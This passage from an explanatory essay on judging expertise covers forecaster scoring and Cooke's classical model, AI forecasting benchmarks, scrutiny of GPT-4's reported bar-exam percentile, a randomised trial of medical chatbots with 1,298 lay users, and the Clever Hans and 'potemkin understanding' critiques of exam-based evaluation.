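Past accuracy is harder to fake. In a later forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, Tetlock's group chose a few "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people by their results alone. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject specialists on 38 questions about such subjects as AI, climate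 change and pandemics, and found them about equally accurate overall.

### Scoring two experts on ten questions

An evaluator who cannot find the kind of track record Goldman recommends can create one by testing the experts on questions from their field. She chooses questions whose answers the experts do not know but she does, or soon will. She asks for probabilities as well as answers so that she can also measure calibration, which is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches the share of his answers that turn out to be right.

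Suppose two experts answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and each gets seven right. The first is 95% sure of every answer and the second is 70% sure. The Brier score takes the difference between the probability an expert gave to an event and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the result over all the questions. Lower scores are better.

| | First expert | Second expert |
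|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 70% |
| Penalty for each right answer | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| Penalty for each wrong answer | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.70² = 0.49 |
| Total for seven right and three wrong | 2.725 | 2.10 |
| Brier score | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The first expert does worse than that despite being right seven times out of ten, because the scoring heavily penalises his three confident mistakes. The second expert is perfectly calibrated on this test. But ten questions is a small sample, and if the first expert had got one more right, he would have scored 0.1825 and beaten the second.

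Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which turns such results into weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) explain how it works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Experts usually estimate quantities, such as the concentration of a pollutant, by giving a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. They do this for both the test questions and the questions the client needs answered.

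Each expert then receives two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's probabilities were correct. With ten 90% ranges, an expert should miss about once. Two or more misses would happen by chance 26% of the time, but seven or more only about nine times in a million. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ones. The model multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

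In the yes-or-no example, someone whose 95% confidence was justified would make three or more mistakes in ten only about 1% of the time. The second expert, who was 70% confident, made three mistakes, as expected. If the cut-off excludes the first expert, the second gets all the weight. If the first expert then gives a new event a 95% chance and the second gives it 70%, the weighted forecast is 70%, while a simple average would be 82.5%.

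Cooke objects to adding up Brier scores question by question. A forecaster who gives every toss of a coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same score whether it lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time. But if the coin always lands heads, a rival who noticed this would get a much better score. The objection matters more when an evaluator is deciding whether to take one expert's probabilities at face value than when she is deciding which of two experts is better.

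### Whether the weights work on new questions

An expert who did well on ten questions may have been lucky. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi looked for signs of such luck in 49 professional studies, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit (*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, 2019). Only 133 of the 516 experts gave probabilities that passed a standard statistical test, though most panels had at least one of them.

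They then built imaginary experts by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times per study, so that one imaginary expert's answers might come from several real people. If differences between experts were only luck, a real panel's average accuracy should land in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some specialists are therefore persistently better than others at this task, and a test can detect the difference.

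Weighting specialists by their performance on a few questions may not improve the next forecast. The analyst Clemen tested this by removing one question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the same procedure to larger sets and found a significant advantage for performance weights in one analysis but not in the other.

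Colson and Cooke reply that the procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, which moves the combined forecast to 68% for heads, although the outcome to be predicted is the missing tail.

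They instead used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the other 20% to check them, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten questions, for example, has 45 possible splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 studies in Cooke and colleagues' larger set. If the two methods were equally good, a result as lopsided as 42 out of 49 would occur less than once in a million times.

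On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted forecasts scored better overall than the equally weighted ones because their ranges were much narrower, but their average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. Someone mainly worried that the true value will fall outside the range might reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke, who invented the method, co-wrote both validation studies.

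These checks use experts' performance on some test questions to predict their performance on others. They can't show that an expert who does well on the test will do well on the client's real question, whose answer usually remains unknown. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that superior performance in one domain hardly transfers to others. Burgman and colleagues recommend test questions of the same kind as those the experts must answer for the client, such as questions from earlier cases or other places. Such questions also help in fields where it takes a long time to learn who was right, because the answers already exist and the experts have not seen them.

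For some questions, there are no similar past questions on which to test forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can measure forecasters' calibration on when AI with general human-level abilities will arrive, and proposes testing them on nearer milestones. It cites an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 on how fast AI would improve at benchmarks such as competition mathematics. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. Their record on other subjects was a poor guide to their accuracy on this one.

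### AI forecasters

AI systems can take the same kind of test, but it is harder to find questions whose answers they can't look up. A language model's training data may include reports of an event, or the model may find one while searching the web. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a research review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched superforecasters because they rested on events that had already happened. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not solve the problem. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data, as Epoch AI points out.

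AI systems have improved quickly on such questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 could not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% in a live tournament. In 2024 the best models had a Brier score of about 0.122 on ForecastBench, close to the general public's 0.121 and behind the superforecasters' 0.096. ForecastBench now uses a scale on which 50 matches guessing and 100 is perfect. On April 20, 2026, superforecasters scored 70.9 and the best AI system scored 67.9, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

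By July, the difference in accuracy between superforecasters and AI systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was no longer statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

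Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

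Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably done better than the market price they were given. A program that repeated the price would therefore look like an excellent forecaster on these questions.

Each season, ten of Metaculus's best forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as competing AI systems at the same time. Metaculus then compares the Pros as a team with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest score as −0.26, a gap far too small to show that the Pros were really ahead. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the Pros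 by mid-2027.

The best individual people still did slightly better than the best individual AI systems. Pros took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Selection also mattered for the AI systems, as a team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten.

In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to everyone, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. A month earlier, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies had cautioned in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. But the ForecastBench and Metaculus comparisons have different weaknesses, and in both, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best people on standard questions.

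Those questions are about whether something will happen. People making decisions usually want to know what would happen under each option, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions like this, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026 the institute was working on a new test, and its experts thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

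## Professional exams: GPT-4's bar score and a medical trial with 1,298 people

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure and discussed what it meant for the legal profession.

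The Uniform Bar Exam has a maximum score of 400. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two practical writing tasks. GPT-4 got 158 points for the multiple-choice half and 140 for the written half, a total of 298. In most states that use the exam, 270 is enough to pass.

### GPT-4's percentile and the comparison group

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th percentile figure came from. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for this one. Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam, provided the best clue in a draft paper, where a footnote mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. A chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

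Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 repeaters and 284 first-time takers sat it. The middle score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, and its percentile fell each time:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
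|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the whole exam among those who passed, but the 45th fits his other figures better. He estimates that of every 100 first-time takers, 31 score below 270 and fail, and 62 score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

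A client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer would want to know how GPT-4's score compares with those of people who passed the bar exam, since only they can practise. But Martínez notes that candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass, so outscoring them by a few points means less than it would on a competitive entrance exam.

He also repeated the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the published 75.7%. Changing the prompt affected the score more. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer each question and 79.5% when he added sample questions with worked answers. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

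### Essay grading and contamination

The written half is closer to a lawyer's daily work, and GPT-4's score for it is less certain. In a real exam, graders receive detailed guidelines for each question, train together and mark 30 sample essays so that they apply the same standard. Lawyers who co-wrote Katz's paper marked GPT-4's essays and reported no such guidelines or training. At first they also knew whose essays they were marking. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland's examiners, who say that these are neither average nor necessarily perfect. Nobody outside Maryland's board knows what marks those answers received, so it is hard to say what mark a similar answer deserves.

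Katz and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, acknowledging that such grading always varies but arguing that the sample answers and the use of several reviewers made it unlikely that they were wrong about GPT-4 passing. They had also sent essays to independent lawyers without saying who wrote them, and the lawyers' marks were as high or higher. Martínez agrees that GPT-4 almost certainly passed, because it had 28 points to spare. Its rank is much less certain, because if the graders were too generous by 9 points, its written work would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers, and below the 5th among licensed lawyers.

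The multiple-choice score may also be inflated by contamination, which is the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model can repeat an answer that it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Martínez makes the milder point that GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it effectively took a closed-book exam with the books open. This is unfair to the human candidates, but it doesn't make the knowledge useless, since practising lawyers can look things up too. Recognising the questions themselves would be a worse problem, and Martínez's replication cannot rule that out because it used official questions that the organisers had already released.

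Even an uncontaminated score might not measure the ability to practise law, which is a question of construct validity. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its four-option multiple-choice questions differ from lawyers' daily work. A test designed for people may also measure something different when a model takes it.

Legal essays remained difficult for the next generation of models. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, April 2026) reports the results of three models on 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked 189 answers. The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real exam anything below 25 is an automatic fail. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent the models cited. About 15%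 of the references to laws and 67% of the references to precedents were false or misquoted.

The models did badly even though the exam papers were several years old and they may have seen some of them in training. However, the faculty marked only AI answers, and a strict marker would have lowered a whole subject's average. The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, released between early 2024 and April 2025. They were already old when the results appeared, and their developers have since replaced all three, so the marks are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would do on the same essays.

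### Ten medical scenarios, with and without a user

Neither bar exam study involved a client. Medical researchers have tested more directly whether a model that does well on professional questions also helps the people who consult it. The main trial is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

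Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios, each about a person at home with a health problem. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The scenarios were new, so no model could have been trained on them.

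The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they had to choose a level of care and name the conditions that had influenced their choice.

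When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

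The gap was smaller for choosing the level of care. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and people using them in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Random guessing among the five options would be correct 20% of the time.

These results could mean that the models lacked medical knowledge, or that they had it but it did not reach the people using them. Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, favours the second explanation, telling Reuters in a story carried as Newsmax's *Study* (2026) that "the knowledge may be in those bots". The models' 94.9% score for identifying conditions supports him. For choosing a level of care, both explanations are partly true. The models got about 44 of every 100 cases wrong on their own and their users got at least 56 wrong, so perfect communication would have removed only some of the errors.

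The scoring may also exaggerate the gap for conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer list had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when they answered alone, part of their lead came from their longer lists. List length cannot explain the gap for level of care, which had only one right answer, but that gap was also much smaller. List length also does not explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups were scored by the same rule.

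### From the first message to the final answer

The researchers searched every conversation for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see how much went missing at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

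Averaged over the three models, the success rate fell from about 95% to 69% before the user chose an answer, then by at least another 34 points between the chatbot's suggestions and the user's answer. Command R+ was the weakest model on its own but named a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

The first loss began with users' opening messages. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the opening message left out important information. One user, whose scenario described the symptoms of gallstones, did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16 cases, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Users could see the scenario throughout, but it also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history,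 and a layperson may not know which facts matter.

The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Others focused on an incidental phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". One told the user to call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

In the best-known example, two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, which told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. In the transcripts, both users mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one sent to hospital said that the headache had come on suddenly. That difference is medically important, and it seems to explain the different advice better than the one Newsmax presents, between the "worst headache ever" and a "terrible" one. A doctor would have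 asked the other user how the headache began, but GPT-4o gave its advice without finding out.

The second loss happened after the chatbot had suggested something useful. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users were only slightly better at picking the right suggestion than someone choosing at random. Part of the fall from 69% comes from shortening the list, but a patient has to shorten it to decide what to do.

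Like Goldman's novice, users had to judge statements that they could not check. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another found a better test, holding back some symptoms and then checking whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted them. The people who used GPT-4o made no better decisions about care than the control group and identified fewer conditions. They were still more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes, apparently because using one had persuaded them that it helped.

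Medical ignorance alone does not explain the second loss. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model by itself. Radiologists with AI assistance have had similar results on chest X-rays.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers rarely run trials with a thousand people before releasing a model. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions from their ten scenarios, to test whether a model's exam score on a condition predicted how well people with that condition would do when they used the model.

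Across the scenarios, the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to their users' results. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark, and their scores were higher than their users' success rates in nearly every comparison. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions about a condition correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

An exam question lists the relevant symptoms, usually in medical language, and the examiner reads the answer directly. The exam therefore skips both stages at which the trial's participants lost information. Contamination is a less likely explanation for the gap. The models may well have trained on MedQA's questions, which are public, but they also did well on the ten unpublished scenarios.

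The lack of a relationship is less certain than the size of the gap, because there were only ten scenarios and the number of matching exam questions ranged from 40 for pneumonia and anaemia to 6 for tinnitus. A score based on 6 questions is too imprecise to predict much. A larger study might find that exam scores have some predictive value, but it could not justify assuming that a high-scoring model will be useful to its users.

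Having another model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as someone with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, and both results were better than those of real people.

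The simulation did not reliably identify which scenarios people would find hard, so researchers could not correct its optimism by subtracting a constant amount. When a scenario was 10 points easier for simulated patients, choosing the right level of care was only 2 to 3 points easier for people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. These estimates are very uncertain, again because there were only ten scenarios. But the simulated patients also behaved unlike a population of people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

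Simulated customers have the same weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared real people with language models playing people who contact customer service. AI agents completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at once, put up with the agent's errors and never showed real frustration. A language model playing a patient may likewise mention the relevant symptoms, even when its instructions say it has no medical knowledge.

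### Newer models

The trial tested models from 2024, so its results may not apply to newer ones. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound and say that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, though perhaps not with real users. A GP who worked on the trial says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (April 2026) that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but the article does not identify those studies.

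*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by adding a relative who played down the symptoms. In emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care 52% of the time. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

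This is evidence for the first claim, that the model lacks knowledge or misapplies it, because no member of the public took part. But according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases. These were the only unambiguous emergencies, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. With 16 versions of each, the model made 33 errors in 64 attempts. The paper also argues that the test's format contributed to the failures. To examine this, the researchers gave the original cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and changed the wording of the question and the required form of the answer while keeping the medical facts the same. This is the right way to separate a model's judgement from its response to an exam format. Martínez similarly found that different instructions moved GPT-4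 by dozens of percentiles.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) looked at the start of the conversation, where Bean's participants first lost information. On July 28, 2026, they tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases they had written, each beginning with a vague and harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient reports throwing up and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that he has diabetes, has skipped his insulin and is breathing abnormally, which are signs of ketoacidosis.

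In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient the most important question, about long-term illness or medication, in its first reply. Hua and colleagues then added a general instruction to ask the most urgent questions before giving advice. With this instruction, home-care advice came first in none of the 12 conversations, but only one of the three models asked about illness or medication at the start.

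Even without the instruction, the models did correct patients who announced an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help, in 8 of 9 cases. The study used only four patient cases, chosen to illustrate a problem. The researchers ran each once per model and condition, and scripted what the patients said. The study shows that models released well after Bean's trial can still begin with advice, but not how often this harms anyone.

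### Real patients

The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out that a patient in pain may describe symptoms differently from a volunteer reading a script. Real patients know where it hurts and have a stronger reason to pay attention than Bean's participants, who received £2.25 each. But real patients may also be frightened, or may not have noticed a symptom that the scenario spelled out.

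The largest study with real symptoms, Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, either from a standard medical interview or chosen by the model, before listing possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the chatbot's lists for 1,228 people who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional.

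The versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that did not. It made no significant difference whether the model followed a doctor's standard questions or chose its own. All five versions used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from how it gathered information. This supports the second claim about the first stage of the conversation, that the model knew enough to make a diagnosis but lacked the facts.

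In 517 cases, clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists. SymptomAI's lists were significantly more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. But the clinicians could not ask questions or examine the patient, so the comparison measures how well each could use a transcript, not how well a doctor would have done with the patient in the room. Breda and colleagues scored the model's conclusions but not what its users believed or did afterwards, which is the stage where Bean's participants lost the most.

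*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes a smaller Google study in which AMIE, a medical chatbot, interviewed patients before urgent appointments at a Boston practice while doctors watched for danger. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the doctors did not have to stop any of the 98 conversations for safety reasons, though they flagged one invented statement and added clarifications in five cases. According to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future*, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three suggestions included it in 75%.

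These are good results for a system that could only exchange text and had no access to medical records. But every patient went on to see a doctor, so nobody had to act on AMIE's advice alone. Doctors read AMIE's transcript before 44 of the visits and said it helped them prepare for 33 of them. In this arrangement, a professional can judge the chatbot's suggestions, so the layperson does not have to pick the right one from a list.

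Two later experiments come closer to measuring what patients take away from a chatbot. One of them, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, October 2026), reported on 802 US adults preparing for medical appointments. Some used a chatbot designed to collect their medical background and help them list questions for the doctor. Others used the same underlying model with minimal instructions. The structured version took account of the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, compared with roughly 90% for the other. As in SymptomAI, a better-designed conversation improved the result without a better model. But clinicians' and participants' assessments were not significantly correlated, so a patient's feeling of being well prepared did not reliably predict how a clinician would judge the conversation.

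*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment published in July, gave some patients access to a chatbot and asked their doctors about them. The doctors found that these patients were easier to talk to, described their symptoms more clearly and understood their condition better, but were less willing to follow medical advice. This is the most direct sign so far that some of a chatbot's knowledge reaches its users. The measure is still indirect, because a doctor who hears a patient use the right terms may overestimate how much the patient understands, much as Fox's listeners overestimated him.

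None of these studies repeats Bean's design with a newer model. SymptomAI and AMIE show that a chatbot can get the facts it needs from real patients, which removes much of the first loss. To find out about the second loss, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a current model or their usual sources and score their decisions. The control group would be harder to arrange than it was in 2024, when few search engines put an AI-written summary above their results. According to Newsmax, Mahdi's team plans to run a similar study in other countries and languages and repeat it over time to see whether the results change.

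## Right answers without the concept: Clever Hans and "potemkin understanding"

The participants in Bean's medical trial gained little from models with high exam scores, partly because information was lost in conversation. An exam score can also mislead in a more basic way, when a candidate gives right answers without the ability the examiner wants to measure. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s by a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof and also seemed to read and tell the time. A commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf watched him in 1904 and found no trickery. Hans could answer strangers correctly even when von Osten was absent, which seemed to rule out secret signals.

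### The questioner who did not know the answer

Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time and published his results in 1907. His most important control was to use questioners who did not know the answer. For example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum, which neither man knew. In the figures usually quoted, Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and 6% of the time when he did not. Hans also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner.

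Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small movements that people made without realising it. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at his hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped. His right answers depended on somebody in front of him knowing the answer, so they weren't good evidence that he could add.

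Pfungst's method was to remove one thing that could produce right answers without the ability, keep the task otherwise the same, and check whether the answers were still right. Sometimes they are, as with Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 objects. Researchers in Leipzig put ten of the objects in one room while Rico and his owner waited in another, and the owner then asked for two of them, one after the other. Rico could not see anybody while he chose, so he could not have relied on people's visual cues, as Hans did. He fetched 37 of 40 objects correctly, when he would have got about four by guessing. But the test only required fetching, so it leaves open whether Rico took "sock" as the name of a thing or as an order to bring it.

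With a language model, the cue is more likely to be in the wording of a question. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted models' scores drastically. These changes don't make the problem harder, so a drop in the score suggests the model relied partly on the familiar wording.

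In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) went further in testing the claim that models can only reproduce superficial regularities, such as which words tend to follow which. They described invented languages in ordinary English and asked models to write in them without seeing any examples. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so a model that merely continued familiar sequences would break them. The researchers collected 50 outputs for each rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most rules, though some did much better than others.

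These successes are stronger evidence than the failures. Pfungst's control made the sum no harder, but writing in an invented language is much harder than writing in English, so a model that fails may have depended on familiar patterns, or it may have understood the rule and lost track of it. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore claim only that some models can follow the meaning of an instruction when it conflicts with the usual patterns, not that they understand language as people do.

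### Why a few questions are enough for people

Pfungst's method works only if the investigator can guess which cue to remove. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) began instead by asking why anyone accepts a few right answers as proof that a person understands something.

Their example is the haiku, a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Somebody who understands the concept could in principle sort every poem ever written into haiku and non-haiku, but examiners ask only for a definition and perhaps an example or two. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. A person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will expose the mistake. Examiners write their questions to catch such mistakes.

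The argument can be put precisely in three definitions:

- An interpretation of a concept is a function f that takes any relevant string of text, such as a poem or a proposed definition, and returns 1 if the string is valid and 0 if it is not. Exactly one interpretation, c, is correct.
- Let P be the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that if f belongs to P and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c. Anyone who judges the keystone strings correctly must therefore have the concept.
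- A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with c on every string in S but f ≠ c. Each string x for which f(x) ≠ c(x) is a potemkin. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them.

Suppose people hold only three interpretations of a haiku, those in the first three rows of this table. The entries show whether someone with each interpretation would accept a poem with the given syllable pattern:

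| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 4-6-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| A person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| A person who thinks any three short lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. The model rejects it too, so an examiner who knew only about people would conclude that the model understood haiku. But the model accepts the 4-6-4 poem, which is a potemkin. No person in this example would reject the 5-8-5 poem and accept the 4-6-4 one, so the examiner had no reason to ask about both.

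If M is the set of interpretations that models might hold, a keystone set is a valid test for models whenever M = P. Mancoridis and colleagues also write that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do, but their definitions don't support a claim that strong. A model could have a misunderstanding that no person shares and still fail the 5-8-5 question. The test is valid as long as every misunderstanding in M leads to a wrong answer to at least one question in S. We can't assume that human exams meet even this weaker condition. Nobody has a list of the ways in which models misunderstand concepts, and examiners who wrote their questions to catch human mistakes had no reason to cover those that only models make.

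### From defining a concept to using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers themselves marked the definitions and judged 211 of the 224 (94.2%) correct.

The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task. In classification, they decided whether an example fit the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. In generation, the models wrote new examples under constraints, such as a required word or theme. In editing, they changed an example so that it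 did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

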